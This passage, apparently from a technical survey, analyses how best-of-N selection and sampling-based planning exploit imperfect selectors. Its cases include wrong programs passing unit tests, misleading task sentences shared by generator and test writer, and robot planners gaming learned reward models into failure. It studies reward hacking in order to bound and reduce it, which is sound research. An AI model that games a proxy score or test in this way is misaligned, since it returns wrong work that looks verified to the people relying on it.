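One attempt produces a correct program that passes with probability a = tp. It produces a passing program of any kind, correct or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). To succeed on attempt k, the system must reject the first k − 1 programs and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

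S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that at least one program passes within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing programs that are correct, which is the selector's precision on that generator's programs. Extra attempts don't change this share, so it is a ceiling on the product. The formula also holds if the system draws all N programs first and picks one at random from those that pass, because this is the same as putting the programs in random order and taking the first that passes.

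Suppose the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose also that a strong generator writes a correct program 20% of the time and a weak one 2% of the time.

| Generator | N | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned | Perfect selector succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% | 20% |
| Strong | 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 89% |
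| Strong | 100 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Weak | 1 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 93% | 2% |
| Weak | 10 | 13% | 37% | 50% | 18% |
| Weak | 100 | 27% | 73% | 0.1% | 87% |

Both generators write wrong programs that pass at about the same rate, 4% of attempts for the strong generator and 4.9% for the weak one. After 100 attempts, these programs make up 18% of the strong generator's results and 73% of the weak one's. Selection has therefore made them about 4.5 times as common for the strong generator and 15 times as common for the weak one. The difference is almost entirely because the strong generator writes correct programs ten times as often.

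A perfect selector would avoid most of this. Given 100 attempts from the weak generator, it would find a correct program 87% of the time. The tests therefore cause the ceiling, but its height depends on the generator.

Pass/fail tests also limit the damage. They treat all passing programs alike, so a wrong program cannot rank above a correct one that also passes, whereas a reward model can rank an error first. A wrong program's share of the results can grow to at most 1/s times its share of the proposals.

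Wrong programs that pass the tests matter less when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that over N attempts, they lower the success rate by at most N times the average f, compared with tests that never accept a wrong program. If f averages 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious because the system can try again. That is right if the tests never accept a wrong program. Otherwise, halving t reduces precision as much as doubling f, because only their ratio matters. For the weak generator above, either change would lower the ceiling from 27% to 16%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited the checks in a benchmark on reviving old software and found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept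 wrong work.

Mathematics has a similar gap when automatic grading covers only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions as well. Many solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the gap between automatic and human grading persisted as N grew.

### When wrong programs have a cost

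In practice, returning a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than returning nothing, but the results so far count the two the same. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and counted an empty result as 0. They did not penalize computing time. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

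A small but positive number of attempts, such as five, can be best only because tasks differ. For a single task with fixed probabilities, a passing program is equally likely to be correct on the first attempt or the hundredth, so the system should keep trying if a passing program's average value is positive and never start if it is negative. When tasks differ, the generator soon solves the easy ones, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

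Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following probabilities for each attempt, given that all earlier attempts failed the tests.

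| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Wrong share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

A first attempt is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 5.1 times the value of a correct one. The limit falls to 1.4 for a second attempt and 0.7 for a third. If wrong programs do no harm, resampling is worthwhile because unlimited attempts raise the share of tasks solved from 56% to 72%. They also raise the share of tasks with a wrong result from 11% to 28%.

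Real models varied more than this. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. Wrong programs that passed the tests also broke instructions about naming and commenting more often than correct programs did, which matters to anyone who maintains the code or trains a model on it.

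### Two error rates that seem to conflict

Iyengar reanalyzed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and reached what looks like the opposite result. On HumanEval+, the short tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a generator's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs accepted was 0.97 across 17 generators, and 0.95 across ten generators on MBPP+. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found the same order among three generators. Only the CodeContests programs provide evidence independent of the earlier study.

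The two studies use the term "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues take the programs that passed and ask how many are wrong. Iyengar takes the wrong programs and asks how many passed. Both quantities can behave as reported. Take the two generators from the earlier example, and suppose that the strong one's wrong programs now pass 15% of the time instead of 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts each, the counts are:

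| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 200 | 20 |
| Correct programs that pass | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 120 | 49 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 15% | 5% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 40% | 73% |

The strong generator's wrong programs are three times as likely to pass the tests as the weak generator's, but its passing programs are still much more likely to be correct. This is because it writes only four wrong programs for every correct one, while the weak generator writes 49. The tests would have to accept the strong generator's wrong programs about 12 times as often as the weak one's to bring its precision down to the same level.

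The result also depends on how a study averages over tasks. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, each model wrote one program for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks. GPT-4 wrote 145 programs that passed the short tests, and 20 of those (14%) failed the extended tests. Vicuna-7B wrote 19 that passed the short tests, and only one of those (5%) failed the extended tests. GPT-4, the stronger model, therefore did worse in both the number and the share of passing programs that were wrong. Vicuna-7B's share is based on only 19 programs, but repeated sampling gave almost the same share.

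Unlimited resampling can reverse this order. For example, suppose there is one easy task and one hard task, and the tests accept every correct program. The tests are thorough for the easy task but accept some incorrect programs for the hard one.

| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the easy task | 100% | 50% |
| Correct on the hard task | 50% | 1% |
| Wrong programs that pass on the hard task | 30% | 5% |
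| Wrong share of passing programs, one attempt per task | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Wrong share of results, unlimited attempts | 12% | 42% |

With one attempt per task, nearly all of the weak generator's passing programs come from the easy task, where the tests are reliable. With unlimited attempts, the system eventually returns a program for the hard task too, and that program is wrong 83% of the time. Resampling therefore shifts a weak generator's passing programs toward tasks where the tests miss its errors.

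### Errors that are harder to detect

One possible reason a stronger generator's errors would pass more often is that they are subtler. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification*, using language models as judges. Each judge read a worked solution without seeing the reference answer and decided whether it was correct. The tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in words, but not programming.

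Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, so the stronger generator's errors did not come from a separate set of harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators' solutions more often contained contradictions or other visible errors, while strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

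Selection can therefore help a weak generator more than a strong one. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as the average over all solutions that the judge accepted. With GPT-4o as judge, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Over whole collections of problems, the gap between a weak and a strong generator usually shrank by 30% to 50%. The weaker generators mostly remained behind, which is compatible with the ceilings that Stroebl and colleagues found.

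Iyengar qualifies this for selectors that give scores. With a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored all of the 70B model's answers higher, whether right or wrong.

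Developers can correct such a shift by adjusting the threshold. They cannot do this with tests that only pass or fail a program. The judges that Zhou and colleagues used also gave plain verdicts, so some of the drop in detection may reflect greater leniency toward well-written solutions in general. (If the system returns the highest-scoring answer without any threshold, the outcome depends on the race between the top scores of correct and wrong answers.)

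### Generators that fail on the same problems

Generators tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how often a second generator can supply the correct programs that the first one lacks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each model solved 38 of these problems less than 5% of the time.

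Mixing the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, but the gain would have been 5 points if their failures were independent. Larger systems also share failures. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and 175 systems have submitted solutions. No system fixed 26 of the problems, and 67 were each fixed by fewer than 5% of the systems. Better tests would not correct these failures, because the correct candidates are missing.

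Differences in difficulty between problems also limit a single generator. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of MATH problems on average. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Judges that accept the same wrong answers

Another remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges, which helps if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A third of the answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight.

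Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Moving from one call to k calls lowers the precision ceiling when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

in other words, when voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In Iyengar's example, the generator is right 40% of the time. Judges accept 60% of its wrong answers three times out of four and the rest one time in 20, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. With many calls, the vote always accepts the convincing 60% and never the rest. Suppose also that judges always accept 90% of correct answers and always reject the other 10%, so that voting changes nothing for them. The ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%.

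Accepting more wrong answers does not by itself make a vote harmful. If each call instead accepted any correct answer 60% of the time, a large vote would accept every correct answer. The ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%, even though the vote would still accept more wrong answers than a single call.

Real judges gave both kinds of result. In each call, Iyengar picked one of the eight judges at random.

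| | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls instead of one | +5% | −25% |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | +3% | +7% |
| Tasks on which nine calls lower the ceiling | 61% | about 14% |
| Average ceiling, one call | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 71.8% | 63.8% |

On MATH-500, the extra calls improved success little because losses on some tasks canceled gains on others. On GPQA, they raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. Developers therefore need to know how the judges' errors overlap, since they cannot tell from the number of judges whether a vote will help.

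### A mistake shared by the generator and the tests

An overlap between the generator and the selector is more harmful. It can arise when a language model writes the tests from the same description that the generator receives. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such overlaps deliberately by inserting one misleading sentence into each task description, such as a claim that an input list is sorted. They did not change the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct. The generator then wrote 64 programs, and tests written from the misleading description selected one.

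In one task, the selected program stopped at the first even number in a list and assumed that all later numbers were even. The written tests contained no mixed list that would have exposed the mistake. The same pool contained a correct program that was not selected. With the misleading sentence, the share of tests that contradicted the false claim fell by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

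He and colleagues report the accuracy of the selected programs and the accuracy a perfect selector would have reached on the same pools. Comparing the two shows how much of the damage comes from each stage. The table gives their results in percentage points, averaged over the models tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Total loss of accuracy | Fewer pools with a correct program | Worse choice from the pool |
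|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (five models) | 10.2 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| MBPP (three models) | 7.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (three models) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

On MBPP, the pools contained correct programs almost as often as before, and nearly all of the loss came from selection. On HumanEval+, most of the loss came from pools that lacked a correct program. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the pools generated from the misleading descriptions but removed the false sentence from the instructions for writing tests. The selector then passed over correct programs less often with all three test-writing models, which confirms that the tests caused part of the loss.

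Even with the misleading sentence, selection was better than taking the first program for all 11 combinations of model and benchmark. But more of the same selection recovered little of the accuracy lost to that sentence. For one 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, extra tests from the same source raised accuracy by 1.0 point, and a larger pool of programs lowered it by 0.4 points. Evidence that did not depend on the misleading sentence, such as a separate check of each program's robustness, raised accuracy by 4.1 to 5.4 points.

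### Choosing the budget from a labeled pilot

The best number of attempts depends on p, t and f, and on how errors overlap, which can't be estimated from the tests alone. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates them from a pilot set of tasks for which the developer already knows which candidates are correct, usually drawing 32 candidates for each task. It then compares plans that specify which generators to use, how many candidates to draw and how much checking to do. SPLIT predicts each plan's results with the success formula and picks the best plan that fits the budget.

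Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each collection and tested the chosen plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach lost compared with the best plan in hindsight.

| Decision | SPLIT | A fixed rule | Loss with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and attempts, MATH with a simulated selector | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| Generators and attempts, CodeContests with real tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
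| Judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | Always use nine calls | 1.69 |
| Judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | Always use one call | 2.58 |
| Acceptance threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | Always use 0.5 | 2.62 |

The large loss on MATH arose because the fixed rule returned nothing when the budget was too small for the strongest model. With real tests on CodeContests, the advantage over the strongest model was too small to distinguish from chance. The SWE-bench figure comes from a version of SPLIT that allows the selector's accuracy to vary by task. A simpler version, which assumed the same accuracy on every task, lost 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold.

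SWE-bench results also show that checking can do harm when there is only one attempt. A language-model judge with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the system had no second candidate to use instead. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

During use, the system can also move attempts from solved tasks to unsolved ones, because once a program has passed, further attempts on that task cannot improve the expected result. On CodeContests, an adaptive version that did this and also chose the next generator as it went raised success by about 0.6 points at the same total cost.

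SPLIT assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so many near-identical programs could make its results unreliable. The pilot must also resemble later use, and each new generator needs a new pilot because f changes with the generator. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest SWE-bench systems to forecast the combined coverage of all 175, every method badly underestimated how many problems the later systems would solve.

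## Robot plans searched against a reward learned from preferences

A robot can generate a few hundred short plans, predict where each would lead, score the results and act on the best ones. Engineers often write the scoring formula by hand. When a goal is hard to put into a formula, they can instead train a reward model on people's comparisons, much as developers do for chat assistants.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Soovadeep Bakshi and Apurba Bose measured how such a planner performs as selection pressure increases. They used simulated robots, for which the true value of every plan is known, so they could compare the reward model with a perfect selector.

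### Generating and weighting plans

Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a method from *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015). Williams, Drews and colleagues used a version of MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, replanning about 40 times a second (*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, 2017).

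Bakshi and Bose's generator starts from a cloned policy, which is a network trained to copy recorded behavior. For a robot arm, they trained it on 10 scripted demonstrations. At every step, the system does the following:

1. The cloned policy supplies a plan for the next 20 steps.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to the actions in each.
3. A simulator computes where each plan would lead, and the reward model scores it.
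4. The planner averages the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the average, and the process starts again from its new position.

One attempt at an arm task lasts 150 steps, so the planner scores 38,400 plans along the way.

Each plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/λ), where the temperature λ controls how strongly the scores count. At λ = 3, a plan that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times its weight. At λ = 0.1 it gets about 22,000 times the weight, and at λ = 0.01 the top plan usually gets nearly all the weight, which amounts to best-of-N over plans. Lowering the temperature raises selection pressure without enlarging the pool. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search.

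### Training the reward model

The reward model learns from pairs of short clips of behavior instead of pairs of written answers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up the rewards their model assigned to each moment. If a person called two clips equally good, they trained the model to predict an even chance of preferring either one. Bakshi and Bose treat the answer "can't tell" the same way.

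Bakshi and Bose used labels from three sources. For each of two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they took 2,000 existing crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm tasks, a program imitated a noisy human judge and agreed with the true ranking 86% to 88% of the time. They also labeled some arm clips themselves, without knowing the true scores. On 300 pairs from the drawer task, one of them answered "can't tell" for 18% and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

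### Harder selection, lower returns

The table shows the average true return, which is the total reward in one attempt under the task's real scoring formula. The perfect selector plans with that formula.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Plain average of the plans | Reward model, gentle search | Reward model, hard search | Perfect selector, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
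| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the reward model did worse than the cloned policy in every row. The largest loss was with the human labels, where the return of 216 was 76% below the cloned policy's. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. Gentle search with the human-label reward model opened it in 20 of 20, but under the stronger selection pressure at temperatures of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature.

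A perfect selector, which uses the true reward, avoided the loss in every task except Hopper, where hard search still made the robot fall over before the end of most runs. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, so a plan can earn a high return over those steps and still lead to a fall later.

Selection did help on one task, in which the robot had to open a window. The return was 295 without selection and between 375 and 392 under hard search, regardless of how many labels the reward model was trained on. On a button-pressing task, selection made no clear difference.

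These runs varied the temperature and kept the pool at 256 plans. In a separate test of best-of-N, the generator produced N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action, and a reward model picked one. A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, best-of-N did much worse from N = 16 onward, with returns of 530 and 375. On the plate, it was already worse than a single noisy action at N = 4. With 2,000 comparisons, it beat a single noisy action at every N. A perfect selector recovered the noise-free cloned policy's return, so the pools contained good actions.

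Bakshi and Bose let the planner use the exact simulator, so faulty physics can't have caused these losses. When they replaced the simulator with a learned model of the robot's movements, harder search still lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650, while a perfect selector reached 1,013. But the robots are all simulated, the reward models are small networks, and most entries in the table average only 10 or 20 runs.

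### Why held-out accuracy did not predict the losses

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons held out of training. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% of these comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's 256 proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If scores and returns are roughly normally distributed, it ordered about 52% of proposal pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance. The Hopper model had a correlation of only 0.08 between predicted and true reward at each step on its labeled data, but reached 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

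For gentle search, the correlation ρ on the proposals predicts the gain. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The average true return of the weighted plans then rises by about

√2 × ρ × d

standard deviations. At d = 0.5, this is 0.05 for the drawer model and 0.47 for the Hopper model. The predicted initial slope matched the measured one to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings.

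The two checks differ because labeled clips often show very different behavior, such as a steady attempt and a clumsy one. The planner's proposals all start from the same position and vary a single plan, so the reward model has to rank plans that are nearly alike.

The human labels lacked this information. Bakshi and Bose retrained the reward model on the same 300 drawer pairs with different labels. When they put every pair in its true order, including the 55 that the person had called ties, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they left out the 55 ties instead, the drawer never opened, even with the remaining pairs in their true order. The 97.6% agreement between the person and the true ranking excludes these ties, so it doesn't cover the pairs that mattered most here.

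Recorded runs show two kinds of failure. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner that the labeled data did not cover and stayed there, while the reward model's score for the run rose. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the drawer handle, and its score fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret the first failure as extremal Goodhart and the second as the optimizer's curse repeated at every replanning step, but they did not test these explanations directly.

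### How much the errors can cost

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage from a single choice. Let w be a plan's weight divided by the weight it would have if all plans counted equally. Without selection, every plan has w = 1, while a plan that counts double has w = 2. The average of w is always 1.

The true gain from selection is the average of (w − 1) times the true return, over all the proposals. The predicted gain is the average of (w − 1) times the score. If e is a plan's score minus its true return, the predicted gain exceeds the true gain by the average of

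(w − 1) × e.

Since w − 1 averages zero, subtracting the mean error from every e changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then says that the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ, the error spread, is the standard deviation of e across the proposals, and s is the root mean square of w − 1. Bakshi and Bose treat s as the distance the planner has moved from its proposals. Without selection, s is zero. If k of N plans share all the weight equally, s is √(N/k − 1), which is about 16 when only the best of 256 plans is kept.

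The limit is exact when each plan's overrating is proportional to its extra weight, so it cannot be tightened without knowing more about the errors.

Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Subtracting σ × s from the predicted gain gives the gain the planner can guarantee.

| Plans sharing the weight | Distance moved, s | Predicted gain | Largest cost of errors | Guaranteed gain |
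|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Best 32 | 2.6 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Best 1 | 16 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

Averaging the best quarter is safe here, while picking the single best plan could make the result much worse than not selecting at all.

A larger pool weakens the guarantee for the single best plan. With normally distributed scores, the best plan's lead over the average grows only about as fast as √(2 log N), while the possible loss from errors grows as √(N − 1). In the same example, the guaranteed result is −0.2 at N = 16, −5.2 at N = 256 and about −28 at N = 4,096. Huang and colleagues found the same √N growth in possible loss for language models. These figures are worst cases, and selection can still help, as it did on the window.

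### When to stop selecting

Sometimes no choice of weights can guarantee a gain. By the same inequality, the predicted gain is at most s times the spread of the scores. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most

s × (spread of the scores − spread of the errors),

which cannot be positive if the errors vary as much as the scores do. The best guarantee then comes from weighting all the plans equally.

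Below this threshold, Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from giving each plan that scores above a cutoff a weight proportional to its lead over the cutoff, and giving every other plan zero. This is called the chi-squared rule, after a measure of distance between distributions that equals s². The planner sets the temperature so that λ × s = σ, which it can check from its own weights. These weights favor the top plan much less than exponential weights do.

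People's comparisons determine the scores only up to scale, so Bakshi and Bose also express the threshold as a correlation, ρ, between scores and true returns. Rescaling the true returns to best fit the scores leaves an error spread of √(1 − ρ²) times the score spread. Any positive ρ then allows some guaranteed gain, but the drawer model's ρ is 0.07, so its error spread is 99.8% of its score spread and the rule would hardly select at all.

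When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true error spread, it caused no loss at any of 2,042 recorded states. Its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Hard exponential search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that replans 150 times has many chances to reach such a state.

The guarantee covers only each individual choice among 20-step plans. On the plate task, selection increased the true return within those 20 steps, summed over an episode, but the loss came from what happened after those 20 steps.

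### Remedies

In practice, nobody knows the true error spread, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the reward model agrees with a share c of these rankings, the estimated correlation is sin(π(c − ½)). Agreement on 75 pairs gives 0.71, and selection is turned off if the model agrees on 50 or fewer. The estimate is rough because chance alone shifts the count by about five pairs. In the main tests, an oracle ranked the pairs by true return, which no deployed robot could do.

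A second remedy is to train five reward models and score each plan by their average minus one standard deviation, which penalizes plans they disagree on. The table compares both remedies with the cloned policy alone.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, one reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
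| Hard search, five reward models with penalty | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Rule calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated rule completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and never did badly, but it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. With human labels, it always turned selection off, so it scored the same as the plain average. On the window task, where selection helps, the rule achieved only part of the gain because it was cautious.

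The ensemble worked on the drawer with synthetic labels because its five models disagreed about the unfamiliar corner. It failed with human labels, where the models shared the same mistakes. Across all settings, disagreement among the models underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

Calibrating with human rankings carries a similar risk. When the person who labeled the training clips also ranked the 100 proposal pairs, the planner selected too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, it barely selected and succeeded in all 10. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the reward model look better because the remaining pairs were easier. Correcting for the ties raised the planner's success with the first person's rankings to 10 of 10. Only two people took part, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen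 but not how often.

The most effective remedy was to collect labels from the planner's own runs. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 ordinary comparisons, ran the planner with it, and added 250 comparisons from those runs. With the total still at 500 labels, the return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the ensemble penalty raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's return and level with the return from 2,000 ordinary labels.

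### More planning with learned world models

Other researchers have tested longer searches with a different selector. Their planner uses a world model, a network that predicts the result of a robot's actions, often as a compact summary of the next camera image. The planner scores each plan by how close its predicted result is to a goal image, so errors in the predictions become errors in the scores.

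Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the planning effort for a single decision in a task where a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. The planner improved one plan step by step instead of sampling many. With 4, 8 and 12 improvement steps, it solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. This is very weak evidence because the 16 cases came from eight scenes, each run with two related world models, and both drops occurred in the same scene. In that scene, the extra steps improved the plan's score but the task failed, and Chen does not establish why. The study did not test MPPI.

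Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, provide much stronger evidence. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, using MPPI or the cross-entropy method (CEM). In their setup, CEM samples 300 plans, keeps the 30 with the best scores, centers the next 300 on those and repeats this 30 times, so the selector's mistakes shape later proposals.

Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. In one task, a simulated agent had to pass through a door in a wall. CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept getting closer to the goal. In 7 of the 13 combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this share was at most 8%, and in two it was zero.

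Part of the damage on the wall task came from faulty training data, in which the recorded positions changed half as fast as the images showed. After correcting the data, Tian and colleagues cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. Limiting actions to the range seen in training cut the share only to 37%. On a task with a cube, the same limit made no difference, because the harmful plans combined ordinary actions in sequences whose results the model predicted wrongly.

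Ordinary checks did not predict success with world models either. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model several times from different random starting points. Success rates differed by 14 percentage points, but error on held-out data was almost unrelated to how well the robot performed. Accuracy on states that the planner could reach did track success.

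### Which stage's gap is at work

The reward model has a selector blind spot wherever the planner reaches states that the labels never covered. The random noise produces harmful variations as readily as useful ones, and the harmful ones are unflagged errors. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, Bakshi and Bose prove that the number of labels sufficient for safe selection grows in proportion to how much more the proposals vary than the labeled clips, so a generator with wider noise needs a better-trained selector.

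Leaving the labeled data does not always cause a failure, however. On the window task, most states lay outside the labeled data even without selection, yet selection helped. The noise lowered the true return of the cloned plan by only 0.33 standard deviations there, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 across the tasks as a whole, and selection recovered more than this 0.33 loss.

Hard search still lost when Bakshi and Bose changed the length of the plans or the amount of noise, except on HalfCheetah with less noise. This suggests that the failure doesn't depend on one particular setting. But they made only small changes to the generator, so their results don't show whether hard search would also lose with a very different one.

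In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a larger change by altering how CEM generates proposals. They kept the world model, the scoring and the number of plans fixed. The standard version draws every action independently, so movements in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Their version draws one action and holds it for five steps, which is closer to the training data. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, and results improved in all nine combinations of model and task. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same selector.

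The same change hurt another planner, which carries out the single plan with the best score, whereas CEM carries out the average of its best plans. On the block-pushing task, holding each action for five steps reduced this planner's successes from 52 to 34 out of 96. In a closer look at 24 of these attempts, the share of movements outside the range of the training data rose from 5.6% to 35.4%, compared with 0.7% for CEM with held actions. The chosen plans also ended much farther from the goal than the model had predicted. The proposals with held actions included more plans that the model scored too highly. Choosing a single plan made the robot more likely to carry out one of these, while averaging mostly kept its movements within the range of the training data.

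A third approach is to learn from the training data which movements to propose. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn random numbers into short action sequences that resemble recorded behavior in the robot's current state. Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. The world model was no more accurate on the recorded data but was usually more accurate on the planner's initial proposals. Couso Coddou and colleagues retrained the world model along with the network, so their result does not show how much each contributed.

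## Robot actions chosen by a simulator with known errors

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, started with a selector that predicts the robot's movements exactly, then made flawed versions of it by deliberately adding errors. They could then compare the flawed selectors with the exact one on the same generator and tasks. Bakshi and Bose, by contrast, had to measure the mistakes their reward models had picked up in training.

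The generator is a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It produces these in short sequences called action chunks. The policy samples at random, so it can propose many different chunks for the same situation. At each decision, the system does the following:

1. The policy, a version of a model called π0.5, proposes between 1 and 75 chunks.
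2. A physics simulator predicts what each chunk would do over the next five control steps.
3. A formula turns each prediction into a score.
4. The robot, which is itself simulated, carries out the chunk with the highest score for five steps.

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so it contains up to 40 such decisions.

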